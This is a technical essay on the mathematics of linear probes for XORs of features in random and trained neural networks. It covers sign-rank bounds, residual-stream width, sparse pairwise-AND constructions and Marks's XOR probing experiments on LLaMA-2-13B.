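where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) describes this as the first strong lower bound for an explicit matrix. The columns of the XOR table are perpendicular and each has length √(2ⁿ), so the table stretches every vector by exactly √(2ⁿ). The sign-rank is therefore at least 2ⁿ/√(2ⁿ) = 2^(n/2), and so is the required number of dimensions, give or take one for the threshold.

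The proof is short apart from one lemma, as *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) shows. Let the table have N rows and N columns, and scale all the vectors, in k dimensions, to length 1. The lemma allows us to transform them, without changing the sign of any inner product, so that the row vectors are spread evenly over all directions. Then add up the absolute values of all N² inner products:

- The total is at least N²/k. An inner product of unit vectors is at most 1 in size, so its absolute value is at least its square, and with evenly spread vectors the squares average 1/k.
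- The total is at most N times the spectral norm. Each absolute value equals the inner product times the +1 or −1 in its cell, and the spectral norm limits how large such a sum can be.

Together these give k ≥ N divided by the spectral norm.

For 100 features, 2^(n/2) is about 10¹⁵. Marks's model has 5,120 dimensions, so it cannot represent all the XORs among more than 24 features, however thin the margins. RAX therefore cannot hold for XORs of XORs without limit in any model, trained or not, that represents more than a few dozen independent features.

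The same theorem covers tables with fewer columns. If we keep only the XORs of exactly k features, the columns are still perpendicular, and the bound becomes the square root of the number of columns. There are about 75 million ways to choose five features out of 100, so making all the five-way XORs separable takes at least about 8,700 dimensions, again more than Marks's model has. For pairs the bound is only √4,950, or about 70, which leaves open whether a layer far narrower than 4,950 neurons could make every pairwise XOR separable by some small margin. Other methods may not settle such cases easily. *A Z_2-Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds* (2026) lists only three general tools for proving lower bounds on sign-rank, including variants of Forster's, and all three need a table with a large random-looking part.

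In the same discussion, Shah guessed that incidental XORs fade out beyond pairs, so that a model with N features has on the order of N² of them rather than 2^N. The staircase supports this for random layers. Reading the three-way XORs of 100 features well takes at least about 160,000 neurons, since there are 161,700 such XORs, and a single ReLU layer without biases computes none of them at any width. Marks objected that usefulness could not explain where trained models stop, because the pairwise XORs he had found already looked useless. Usefulness plays no role in a random layer, where the number of products at each degree is enough to explain the fading.

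### The network's own output, and depth

Training a probe fits its readout weights to a particular XOR, and a wider layer helps by providing more weights to adjust. The output weights of an untrained network are random. A random mixture of neurons has, on average, the same share of each product as a single neuron, so each pair term's share of the output's variance stays tiny however wide the layer is.

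In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues report that width did not affect the complexity of untrained networks' functions either. Most of their networks were small, with two continuous inputs. Nearly all the ReLU networks produced simple, low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size, but complexity rose steeply with depth in tanh and sine networks.

The XOR of many features is at the opposite extreme, since it flips whenever any one of them flips. Untrained ReLU networks should therefore very rarely compute such an XOR, though this extrapolates from two continuous inputs to many binary ones. ReLU networks can compute complex functions, but doing so requires precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce.

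Training does not always find them either. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers and classify the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. This task is similar to many-way XOR and gets harder as the divisor shrinks. ReLU networks solved it only for 10. For 7 and 4, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions, suitably scaled, solved all three versions.

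Depth does not loosen the counting bound for probes, because a probe on a later layer still has only as many weights as that layer has neurons. The bound also holds with skip connections, because each block adds the new products it computes to a residual stream with a fixed number of dimensions. If the stream has exactly n dimensions and all n features remain perfectly readable, the R² of every pairwise XOR is zero, however many blocks the network has. Making XORs readable there requires a wider stream for the same number of features. One way to get this is to feed in several copies of each feature, as Roger did.

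## Why copying the inputs makes XOR readable

Roger's experiment used synthetic data. Each input was a list of −1s and +1s, and each position was a feature. Roger passed the lists through "10 randomly initialized ReLU MLPs with skip connections" and checked whether a linear readout could find the XOR of two features. The readout failed when every position held a different feature. XOR became readable when Roger built each input by joining many copies of a shorter list end to end.

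Roger ran this test because some probes in Marks's experiments had scored well below 50%, which a sound probe should not do. The comment reporting the result does not include list lengths, numbers of copies or accuracies. The ten MLPs were probably consecutive blocks in one network, since a skip connection runs around a block, but the wording also fits ten separate networks. The explanation below applies in either case.

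### Copies add up to one weight

A single random neuron behaves the same, statistically, whether or not its inputs are copied. Suppose there are n features and k copies of each, so the input has d = nk positions. A neuron has a separate weight for each copy, but all k weights multiply the same value, so only their sum matters. A sum of independent Gaussian weights is also Gaussian. If each weight has the usual variance 1/d, the sum has variance k/d = 1/n, which is the variance a single weight would have if the network received each feature once.

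A random layer of m neurons on the copied input is therefore statistically identical to one on the original. The pair terms are the same, with the same size, and a probe has the same number of neurons to combine. If Roger had copied the inputs, kept the number of neurons fixed and probed those neurons directly, copying would have made no difference.

But designers usually make hidden layers wider when the input is longer, often in a fixed proportion. If a block has a skip connection, its output must be as long as its input. With ten copies of each feature, the residual stream is therefore ten times as long, though it still carries only n features.

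### Reading XOR from two copies

If the neuron from earlier, h = ReLU(3a + b), receives two copies each of a and b, its weights might be 1 and 2 on the copies of a, and 2 and −1 on the copies of b. These add up to 3 and 1, so h is the same as before. The block then multiplies h by an output weight for each position in the stream and adds each result to the input at that position. If the output weights are ½ and −½ for the copies of a and 1 for the first copy of b, the stream then contains a + h/2, a − h/2 and b + h.

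The two copies of a started out equal and now differ by exactly h. A linear readout can subtract one from the other to isolate the neuron's output, average them to recover a, and subtract h from the third number to recover b. It then has everything it needs for ab = 2h − 3a − b − 3:

| a | b | h | a + h/2 | a − h/2 | b + h | 1.5(a + h/2) − 4.5(a − h/2) − (b + h) − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
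| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 5 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column equals ab on every row. With only one copy of each feature, the stream would contain just a + h/2 and b + h, and the four inputs would land at (3,5), (2,1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). As on the original square, the XOR-true pair and the XOR-false pair lie on crossing diagonals, so no line separates them. The neuron has computed the pair term, but the readout cannot separate it from the features.

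### Counting the spare dimensions

With many features, subtracting one copy of a feature from another removes the feature's original value but leaves a random mixture of everything the block computed. Most of that mixture is linear, because random ReLU neurons are mostly linear, so the readout has to cancel these linear parts too. The readout has nk weights, and cancelling all n features imposes n conditions. This leaves an n(k − 1)-dimensional space of readouts that contain only products of features.

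With n = 20 features, there are 190 pairs. If the stream holds one copy of each feature, it has 20 dimensions and none are spare. By the counting bound, the average R² of the XORs cannot exceed 20/190, or about 11%, and it stays far below that as long as the single features dominate the stream. With ten copies, the stream has 200 dimensions, and 180 of them are spare, which is almost one per pair.

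We can get rough accuracies from these counts by using the previous section's equation for random layers, with the number of spare dimensions in place of the number of neurons. The estimates below assume one block with no biases, a hidden layer at least as wide as the stream, and unlimited data for the probe.

| Copies of each of 20 features | Stream dimensions | Spare dimensions | Estimated average R² | Estimated accuracy |
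|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | near 0 | near 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 9% | 62% |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 35% | 77% |
| 10 | 200 | 180 | 67% | 92% |
| 20 | 400 | 380 | 89% | 99.7% |

So we should expect both of Roger's findings, although the change between them is gradual. Ten blocks in a row would probably give somewhat worse results than those in the table, because later blocks multiply the products again, and the resulting longer products fill part of the spare room.

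The number of copies needed, k, grows with the number of features, n. There are as many spare dimensions as pairs of features when n(k − 1) = n(n − 1)/2, which gives k = (n + 1)/2. Near-perfect accuracy takes about twice as many spare dimensions, or k ≈ n. This makes "very redundant", as Roger put it, a strong condition. With 100 features, a fair reading of the XORs takes about 50 copies, in a stream of 5,000 dimensions, and a good one takes about 100 copies, in a stream of 10,000.

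### Padding with zeros would do as well

Rotating the input leaves a Gaussian layer statistically unchanged, because Gaussian weights have the same distribution in every direction. Skip connections preserve this symmetry if the blocks' output weights are also Gaussian. The whole stream then rotates with the input, and a linear probe can undo the rotation.

The k copies of a feature x form a vector of length √k that always lies along the same line. If we rotate the input so that this line becomes an axis, one position contains √k·x and the other k − 1 contain zero. So, up to a rotation, copying each feature ten times is the same as feeding it in once, scaled up by √10, along with nine zeros.

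A network with the padded input should make XOR just as readable as Roger's did, even though no feature appears twice, because the stream has positions that start out empty. Each block writes its random products into these positions, where the probe can read them with less interference from the features.

By the same reasoning, if Roger had kept one copy of each feature and widened only the hidden layers, a probe on the stream would still have failed, because the stream would still have had n dimensions. A probe on the hidden neurons would have succeeded once there were enough of them.

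### Imperfect copies and correlated features

Real networks do not contain exact copies. Suppose a network has ten copies of each of 20 features, and each copy is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two copies of the same feature then have a correlation of 0.81, and the errors in the 200 positions form products of their own.

The participation ratio gives a rough measure of the damage. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the data's principal directions, so N equally strong directions count as N and weak ones count for little. For n features with k copies whose correlation is ρ, it works out at

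nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²).

This equals n for perfect copies and nk for unrelated features. In the example, a 5% error rate raises it from 20 to 29. Twenty-nine features make about 400 pairs, so roughly twice as many products must share the same 180 spare dimensions. That is still far fewer than the 19,900 pairs that 200 independent features would make.

Correlations between features reduce the count below n. In the extreme case, many combinations of features never occur. If 100 features appear in only 50 different combinations, the network receives only 50 different inputs. A stream with 49 dimensions, together with the probe's threshold, can be enough for the probe to read every XOR and every other function of those features.

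### The dimension of the data

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove a theorem in which the length of the input drops out altogether. They place two classes on two flat subspaces of a d-dimensional space, each with r dimensions, that meet only at the origin. The inputs pass through a layer of neurons with standard Gaussian weights w and a quadratic activation, so that each neuron outputs (w·x)². The classes become linearly separable with probability at least 1 − δ once the width is of order

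(r³ / sin²θ) · log(r/δ),

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The required width depends on r, the intrinsic dimension of each class, and not on d.

The proof uses a simple readout that gives a neuron a readout weight of +1 if its weight vector has the longer projection onto the first subspace, and −1 if it has the longer projection onto the second. On average, the +1 neurons then respond more strongly to the first class and the −1 neurons to the second. The rest of the proof shows that with enough neurons, the weighted sum of their responses has the correct sign for every point in both subspaces at once.

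XOR of two −1/+1 features is a special case. The inputs where the features agree lie on one diagonal of the square and the rest lie on the other, so r = 1 and the angle is 90 degrees. With the constants from the proof, the theorem guarantees a 1% risk of failure with about 330 neurons. This guarantee is loose, because two neurons are enough with probability one.

A counting argument improves on it for any r. The two subspaces together span 2r dimensions, and a quadratic function of 2r numbers has r(2r + 1) coefficients. With probability one, r(2r + 1) random quadratic neurons can reproduce every such function. One of these functions is the squared length of x's projection onto the first subspace minus the squared length of its projection onto the second. This difference is positive on the first class and negative on the second. A width of about 2r² is therefore enough, although the readout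 may need large weights and leave a thin margin.

The theorem does not cover XOR when there are more than two features. With n features, the inputs on which a and b agree span n − 1 dimensions, and so do the inputs on which they differ. These two subspaces share n − 2 dimensions, but the theorem requires them to share none. The theorem supports the principle that only the directions in which the data vary affect the required width, but it cannot be used to work out how many neurons Roger's networks needed.

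Experiments by Xu and colleagues support the principle. For each setting, they drew 25 random pairs of subspaces and found the width at which the classes became separable. This width increased with r but did not change when d was raised with r fixed. For layers of ReLU neurons, the required width grew with r in much the same way.

The results on images are weaker evidence because accuracy was measured on the 10,000 training images. A linear classifier on 2,048 to 4,096 random neurons reached near-perfect accuracy on two datasets, with 784 and 3,072 pixel values per image. But a linear classifier can typically fit even arbitrary yes/no labels on about twice as many images as it has neurons to read from, or about 8,000 images for 4,096 neurons, so memorisation could account for much of the result.

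Xu and colleagues also tested whether training destroys separability that was present at random initialisation. They trained two three-layer networks, one with ReLU and one with quadratic neurons, to tell two classes apart. The inputs had 16 dimensions, each class lay in a four-dimensional subspace, and the hidden layers had 128 neurons. In all five runs, linear probes on both hidden layers separated the classes perfectly before training and after each of 100 epochs. Perfect separation before training is unsurprising in the first layer of the quadratic network, because the counting argument requires only 36 neurons when r = 4. The theorem would require about 14,000, even if the subspaces were perpendicular.

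The probes, however, tested for the same label that the networks were learning, so training favoured keeping the classes apart. The test does not show what happens during training to an XOR that is readable at the start but useless for the task.

### How redundant are transformers?

Roger wrote that features are often very redundant in transformers, the type of network behind language models, but perhaps not redundant enough for XOR. Marks thought that more redundancy than he had expected might explain the puzzle. We can compare both views with the spare-dimension count. If near-perfect reading takes k ≈ n copies, a random network needs about n² stream dimensions for n features. A stream of 4,096 dimensions would then have room for the XORs of about 64 independent, balanced features.

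Transformers seem to fall within this limit, judging by measurements of intrinsic dimension. A set of activations may lie near a curved surface, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between nearest neighbours. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that it peaked at about 19 to 22 in six small language models, or 1–3% of the stream's dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated it at about 11 to 81 for models that represent a text as 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found values in the tens that did not grow with the width of the model.

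But a low intrinsic dimension does not mean few yes/no features. The sentences in the last of these studies came from a template with twelve slots, each filled independently with one of 50 words. Tens of coordinates were enough to describe the activations, but recording which word fills each slot takes 12 × 49 = 588 linear dimensions, and combinations of words from two different slots take another 66 × 49² = 158,466. No current language model's stream has room for all of these. (Each word appears in only one sentence in 50, and rare features need less room, which the next section works out.)

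The same study also measured linear dimension, the number of principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance. It was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the width of the stream. The summed effects of single words can fill at most 588 dimensions, so any dimensions beyond that must come from combinations of words. Wider models thus appear to use their extra dimensions at least partly for such combinations, though the measurement does not identify them or show whether a probe could read a particular XOR.

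Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the participation ratio in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. After removing the directions closest to the model's next-word prediction, Guda found that the rest of the stream had only 28 to 64 effective dimensions, out of thousands. These figures would also fit within the limit, but the participation ratio is a poor guide to how many features share the space. A hundred features that all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another have a participation ratio of 10, although 99 of their 100 principal directions each have 70% of an uncorrelated feature's variance. XOR terms are weak, so they would mostly lie in low-variance directions, which contribute little to the participation ratio. Guda's interventions showed that models depend on such directions when they generate text.

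Another approach is to delete part of the activations and test whether a probe can still read a feature. Suppose 4,096 equally strong, independent features filled a 4,096-dimensional stream, each along its own direction, at random angles to the coordinate axes. A probe given only a quarter of the coordinates would predict each feature with an R² of 25%, or about 72% accuracy. With eight coordinates, its accuracy would be barely better than chance.

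Real models lose far less. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first quarter of the numbers representing each text and saw almost no drop in performance on several kinds of task. On classification tasks, two models did nearly as well with eight numbers as with all of them, and choosing the numbers at random gave similar results. Image models are also redundant. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a probe on a random fifth of one layer's neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer.

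However, the text models received an instruction describing the task, and their developers had trained them to respond to it. The one property that the classifier needed may therefore have dominated their outputs, so it remains unclear how redundantly those outputs encode a property that the instruction didn't mention.

Evidence about how many directions carry a single feature is also mixed. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) comes closest to looking for spare copies. It reports the accuracy of probes that detect categories of harmful content, before and after chosen directions were removed from the activations by orthogonalisation. Probes averaged about 90% before the removal, and new probes still averaged about 87% after it. Information about harmfulness therefore remained in other directions, either as further copies or in correlated features such as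 the topic of the text.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the probes for one arithmetic concept used a median of nine directions in language models, and at most 199. A decimal digit has ten possible values, and linear readouts need nine directions to distinguish them even without redundancy, so nine directions do not imply nine copies. The directions for different concepts also overlapped more than chance would predict, so each concept did not have nine directions to itself.

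Whether random products have enough room depends on how many independent features vary in a stream, and none of these studies counts them. For text in general, the number is surely far above 64, which supports Roger's doubt about arbitrary pairs of features. It can be much smaller in a dataset of templated statements like Marks's. A network could therefore make XORs easy to read on such a dataset and still have no room for most of them on ordinary text.

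## Sparse inputs: reading every pairwise AND from a random layer

In Roger's test, every feature was true about as often as false. Many properties of text are rarely true, since a sentence mentions very few of the people, places and topics it could. When only a few features are true at once, a random layer can make every pairwise AND readable with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, which makes the XORs readable too.

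Hänni and colleagues call this the universal AND task. As in their paper, m now counts features and d counts neurons. The input has m features, coded 0/1, of which at most s are true. The layer has to make all m(m−1)/2 pairwise ANDs readable to within ε. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(b_k + b_l − 1), where b_k is the value of feature k. For a million features, that takes about 500 billion neurons.

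They show in Theorem 3 that a random layer can do the same. For any fixed s, a ReLU layer with Gaussian weights and no bias represents every pairwise AND to within ε once it has about 1/ε² neurons, times some power of log m. The chance of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/m.

### Adding and subtracting neurons

The proof constructs a readout for each pair of features, k and l. Each neuron has one weight on k and one on l. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and multiplies the result by a constant.

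Suppose exactly two features are true and the weights have variance 1. If the true features are k and l, each neuron outputs ReLU(x + y), where x and y are its weights on them. Half of the agreeing neurons have two negative weights and output 0. The other half have two positive weights and output 1.60 on average, so the average over all agreeing neurons is 0.80. In the disagreeing neurons, the weights have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average is only 0.33.

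If l is false, its weight doesn't affect the neuron's output. That weight has an even chance of having the same sign as the weight on k, so the two groups have the same average.

| Which of k and l are true | Average output, agreeing neurons | Average output, disagreeing neurons | Average of the scaled readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| one, plus some other feature | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
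| neither, but two other features | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

Each group contains half of the d neurons, so when both features are true the sum averages d/2 × (0.80 − 0.33), or 0.234d. Multiplying by 4.28/d brings this to 1. When the AND is false, the d outputs in the sum have random signs and a mean square of 1, so the sum is typically about √d in size. The readout's typical error (its standard deviation) is therefore 4.28/√d, which is 0.14 with 1,000 neurons and 0.04 with 10,000.

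The theorem requires a small error for every pair on every input, not just a small typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, we can work out how wide the layer must be before an error as large as ½ is expected only about once among all combinations of pair and input:

| Features | Pairs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 4,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 7,500 |

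This is why the theorem has a logarithm. The number of chances for a large error grows as a power of m, but the tails of a bell curve fall so fast that a slightly smaller typical error offsets that growth.

The 0/1 coding is essential here because a false feature then adds nothing to a neuron's sum. In −1/+1 coding, the false features would together add nearly the same amount to a given neuron's sum on every input, typically about √m in size. Most neurons would then stay far from their kinks and act linearly.

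### More true features

With more than two true features, the readout also depends on z, the sum of the other s − 2 weights. Take a neuron with weights of size |x| and |y| on the two features. As with balanced features, it contributes on average only if z is close enough to zero for these two weights to switch the neuron on or off, which here means within |x| + |y| of zero. As s grows, z spreads out over a range of about √s, so the average contribution per neuron shrinks. It approaches 0.25/√s, which is the average of |x||y| (0.64) times the height of z's bell curve at zero (0.40/√s).

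Meanwhile, the neuron's mean squared output grows to s/2. Dividing the noise by the signal gives a typical error of

√(s/2) / (0.25/√s) / √d ≈ 2.8 s/√d.

Exact integration gives the following values when exactly s features are true:

| True features | Typical error | Neurons for a typical error of 0.1 | Average readout of a true AND, if scaled for two true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3/√d | 1,800 | 1 |
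| 3 | 7.3/√d | 5,300 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 12.9/√d | 17,000 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 26.9/√d | 72,000 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 54.7/√d | 300,000 | 0.25 |

Hänni and colleagues state a smaller error, of order √(s/d), in the full proof in their appendix. The last step of the proof divides the noise by the signal but omits the signal's factor of 1/√s, and restoring that factor gives s/√d. The mistake does not affect Theorem 3, which holds s fixed, but it matters if s grows with the network. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) used a different approximate argument to derive an error variance of order s²/d for layers whose neurons all read every feature, which gives the same s/√d rate.

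The last column of the table shows that a readout scaled for two true features gives only 0.52 for a true AND when five features are true. The full proof therefore assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length, which for 0/1 features means the same number of true features. For other inputs, Hänni and colleagues first pass the features through a specially built two-layer network that evens out the lengths. Without that network, the sign readout can still distinguish a true AND from a false one if the layer is wide enough. When between two and five features are true, the readout averages at least 0.52 for a true AND and 0 for a false one, so a threshold of 0.26 can separate them. The AND is then linearly separable, but this readout does not give its value to within a small ε.

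### From AND to XOR

The XOR is b_k + b_l minus twice the AND, so reading both features and their AND to within ε gives the XOR to within ε + ε + 2ε = 4ε.

We can read all three parts from the random layer. To read feature k alone, we add the neurons with a positive weight on k and subtract those with a negative one. With two true features, this readout has a typical error of 2.5/√d. The combined XOR readout has a typical error of 9.3/√d when both features are false, or 0.09 with 10,000 neurons. Reading an XOR as accurately as an AND therefore takes nearly five times as many neurons.

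With sparse features, a residual stream doesn't need several copies of each feature either. Suppose the stream has m positions, one per feature, and a single block with m hidden neurons. All weights have variance 1/m, and two features are true. We can apply the sign readout to the stream by multiplying it by the block's output weights. Errors come from the random layer itself, from overlaps between the output weights of different neurons, and from the raw features in the stream. Together they are about 8.6/√m for an AND and 17/√m for an XOR. With 10,000 features, the typical XOR error is 0.17. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 balanced features would need about 10,000 copies each.

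The OR line is wrong only when both features are true, so high accuracy on sparse data is not evidence of any of this. If each input has exactly two of 100 features true, both features in a given pair are true in only one of the 4,950 possible inputs. To detect the XOR, a test set has to include many more of these inputs than would occur naturally.

A single threshold unit can also detect an AND without a hidden layer, because the line b_k + b_l = 1.5 separates the case where both features are true from the other three. It can't compute XOR, since no line separates XOR's true cases from its false ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, apply the AND rule to features in superposition, where a vector stores more features than it has dimensions. They give each feature a random direction, add up the directions of the s true features, and read each AND from the sum with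 a separate threshold unit. When the number of features, m, is vastly larger than s, and both are large, about 8s·log m dimensions are enough for every pairwise AND to be correct with high probability.

### Why balanced features need so many more neurons

For balanced features, the required width grows as the square of their number, and the sparse result approaches the same law as s grows. If half of the m features are true, the typical error of 2.8s/√d becomes 1.4m/√d, and bringing it down to any fixed level takes a number of neurons proportional to m². A sparse input needs fewer neurons because only the pairs among its s true features interfere with the readout.

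The limit on R² also holds here. When exactly two features are true, each AND is true on a different one of the m(m−1)/2 possible inputs. If all these inputs are equally common, the ANDs are almost uncorrelated, so the counting argument applies almost unchanged. With 100 features and 2,200 neurons, the average R² cannot exceed about 44%, whichever readouts we use.

The sign readout does much worse than that, although hardly any of its errors reach ½ at this width. An AND that is true on one input in 4,950 has a variance of 0.0002. The readout's noise has a variance of 0.008, about 40 times as much, so even after the best rescaling the readout explains only about 2% of the AND's variance. R² is low because it measures the noise relative to the AND's tiny variance, whereas ε-linear representation measures it relative to the gap between 0 and 1.

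The choice of test data can therefore determine whether the layer appears to compute an AND. If an experimenter resamples the inputs so that one pair's AND is true a quarter of the time, that AND's variance rises to 0.19 and the same readout reaches an R² of about 96%, with no change to the layer or its weights. Such resampling can favour one pair at a time, but no single dataset with two true features per input can make all 4,950 ANDs common.

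When an AND is rarely true, false alarms can also far outnumber correct detections. With 1,000 features, a given AND is true on one of 499,500 inputs. With 1,000 neurons and a threshold of ½, its readout also exceeds the threshold on about 55 of the others. The readout classifies 99.99% of inputs correctly, but fewer than one in fifty of its positive answers are right. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes almost all the false alarms but misses about 3% of the true ANDs.

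Li and colleagues find a similar benefit from moving the threshold in their model, where the best choice cuts the required number of dimensions to a quarter. They also show that making the expected number of wrong outputs go to zero takes twice as many dimensions as making every output correct with high probability. This is because all the ANDs share the same stored features, so one unusually bad feature can spoil many ANDs at once, which is rare but raises the average number of errors. The widths estimated above for 100 to a million features use the more cautious standard, a small expected number of errors.

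### Designed circuits

Hänni and colleagues also design a layer for the task. They connect each neuron to each feature with probability log²m/√d, give every connection a weight of 1, and set every bias to −1. A neuron outputs zero unless at least two of its connected features are true. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both. Errors arise when some of these neurons are also connected to other true features, which is rare if the connections and the true features are both sparse.

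The proof guarantees that this circuit works with a width of order log⁸m/ε². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using logarithms to base 2. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the width would be 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features. The proof shows how the width scales but doesn't establish how many neurons a real network would need.

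When few features are true, a dense random layer can work better than the designed circuit because its readout averages over all the neurons instead of the few connected to both features. Newgas estimates the noise variance at order s²/d for dense weights and s/(√d·log²m) for the designed circuit. Training on this task also produces dense weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a pattern similar to a fully trained network's. The plotted example had 10,000 neurons, which is more than one per pair for the 100 features used in most of the experiments, so it does not test how few neurons are enough.

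The random layer also works better when the inputs are in superposition. For a fixed s, the designed circuit then needs a width of about √m/ε², whereas a random layer with d inputs and d neurons keeps its error near 1/√d even if m is a high power of d. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors.

### Readable by a probe, usable by a network

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing m′ features, such as m′ pairwise ANDs, takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. For all the pairs among a million features, that is nearly 4 million neurons, up to a constant factor, which seems to rule out doing it with the 7,500 estimated for the random layer.

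The two results concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, depending on how its parameters are set. Each list needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits to distinguish all the lists. A network with a constant number of n × n weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight can store on the order of n² bits, which gives the bound on neurons. The bound holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

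The random layer is the same for every AND, and only the readout changes. Each readout has d weights, so reading all 500 billion pairs takes 500 billion sets of 7,500 weights. A researcher who trains one probe supplies one of these sets, but a network has to store the weights for every AND it uses. By Adler and Shavit's bound, layers of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For n = 7,500, that is about 6 million, again up to a constant factor, so the network's later layers could use only a tiny fraction of the ANDs a probe could find.

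This limit is nearly attainable. Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs using on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons, provided at most two inputs are true. Its outputs are exact and in superposition, so another such network can take them as input. Allowing s true inputs multiplies the number of neurons required by about s·2^s·log m.

Hänni and colleagues also chain layers, by inserting an error-correcting layer after each AND layer. Their networks of width d can compute sparse logical circuits about d^1.5 features wide, while Adler and Shavit's construction handles nearly d². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact outputs alone cannot explain the different rates, because a linear readout with an error below ½ also becomes exact after a threshold. They attribute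 the gap more to the difference between the tasks.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 3 is asymptotic and does not specify its constants or the power of the logarithm, so the widths calculated here are based on the bell-curve approximation instead of the theorem. It also covers only yes/no features, and Hänni and colleagues expect that real networks may use features with many values or continuous ones.

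The theorem shows that a good readout exists, but not that a probe could learn it from data. The sign readout uses the layer's weights, but a probe is trained without them. With a million features and two true at a time, a given AND is true in about one of every 500 billion inputs, so a natural sample would almost certainly contain no positive examples for training the probe.

The hardest condition to check in a language model is that few features are true. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse in practice. Broad properties such as a text's language or tense may be true of a large share of inputs, and for the XOR of two such features, the quadratic law applies instead.

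## The XOR experiments on language models and their random controls

Marks's experiment used broad features, each true of about half the inputs, so the quadratic law applies. The January 2024 post reporting it, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, also describes a random control, from which Marks concluded that the XORs do not arise by chance. The evidence for XORs in the trained model is stronger than the commenters' objections suggest, but the evidence from the random control is weaker.

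### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. The data were about 1,500 true and false statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with the negation of each. Marks added the prefix "Alice:" to half of the statements, and to their negations, and "Bob:" to the rest. This gives three features: has_alice, has_not (the text contains the word "not") and label (the statement is true).

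Marks recorded the residual stream after layer 14 at the full stop that ends each text, as 5,120 numbers. Marks then trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. The probes for XORs correctly classified all or nearly all of the test texts, including the probe for has_alice XOR has_not, the XOR Marks cared about most because it has no apparent use in the model.

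The result held in two variations. In one, the name came at the end of the text and Marks read the stream there. In the other, the model wrote some random text, Marks added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and the probe's target was the XOR of the two added words.

Marks also centred the activations for negated and unnegated statements separately, subtracting each set's average from the activations in that set. The two sets then had the same mean, so a linear probe could no longer detect has_not, but probes could still detect has_alice XOR has_not.

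This check is more informative than it may seem. With a and n for has_alice and has_not in −1/+1 coding, the average activation for each combination can be written as

constant + a·v_a + n·v_n + an·v_an,

where each v is a direction in the stream. Centring removes the constant and n·v_n, leaving a·v_a + an·v_an. If there were no XOR term, only has_alice would remain, and it agrees with the XOR on half the inputs. The 75% OR line needs both features, so it is no longer available. After centring, a probe without an XOR term should score about 50%.

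The XOR was still a faint signal. Marks ranked the directions of the residual stream by how much the activations varied along them. The first direction matched has_not and the third matched has_alice, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction onward.

### An XOR the model needs

Probes also recovered has_not XOR label, but this XOR is a meaningful feature. It is true exactly when the city is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not". A model has to compute this before it can judge a negated statement. The label is then the XOR of that result and has_not.

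Later studies of truth in language models have mostly examined this useful XOR. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) describes truth with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones in general. The other depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated) and in effect represents the XOR of truth and negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) repeats the analysis on Llama-2 with statements about cities. It finds one direction for the truth of the statement, one for the truth of its unnegated version and one for polarity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) extends the work to other small language models and examines how the number of directions depends on what the model has learned.

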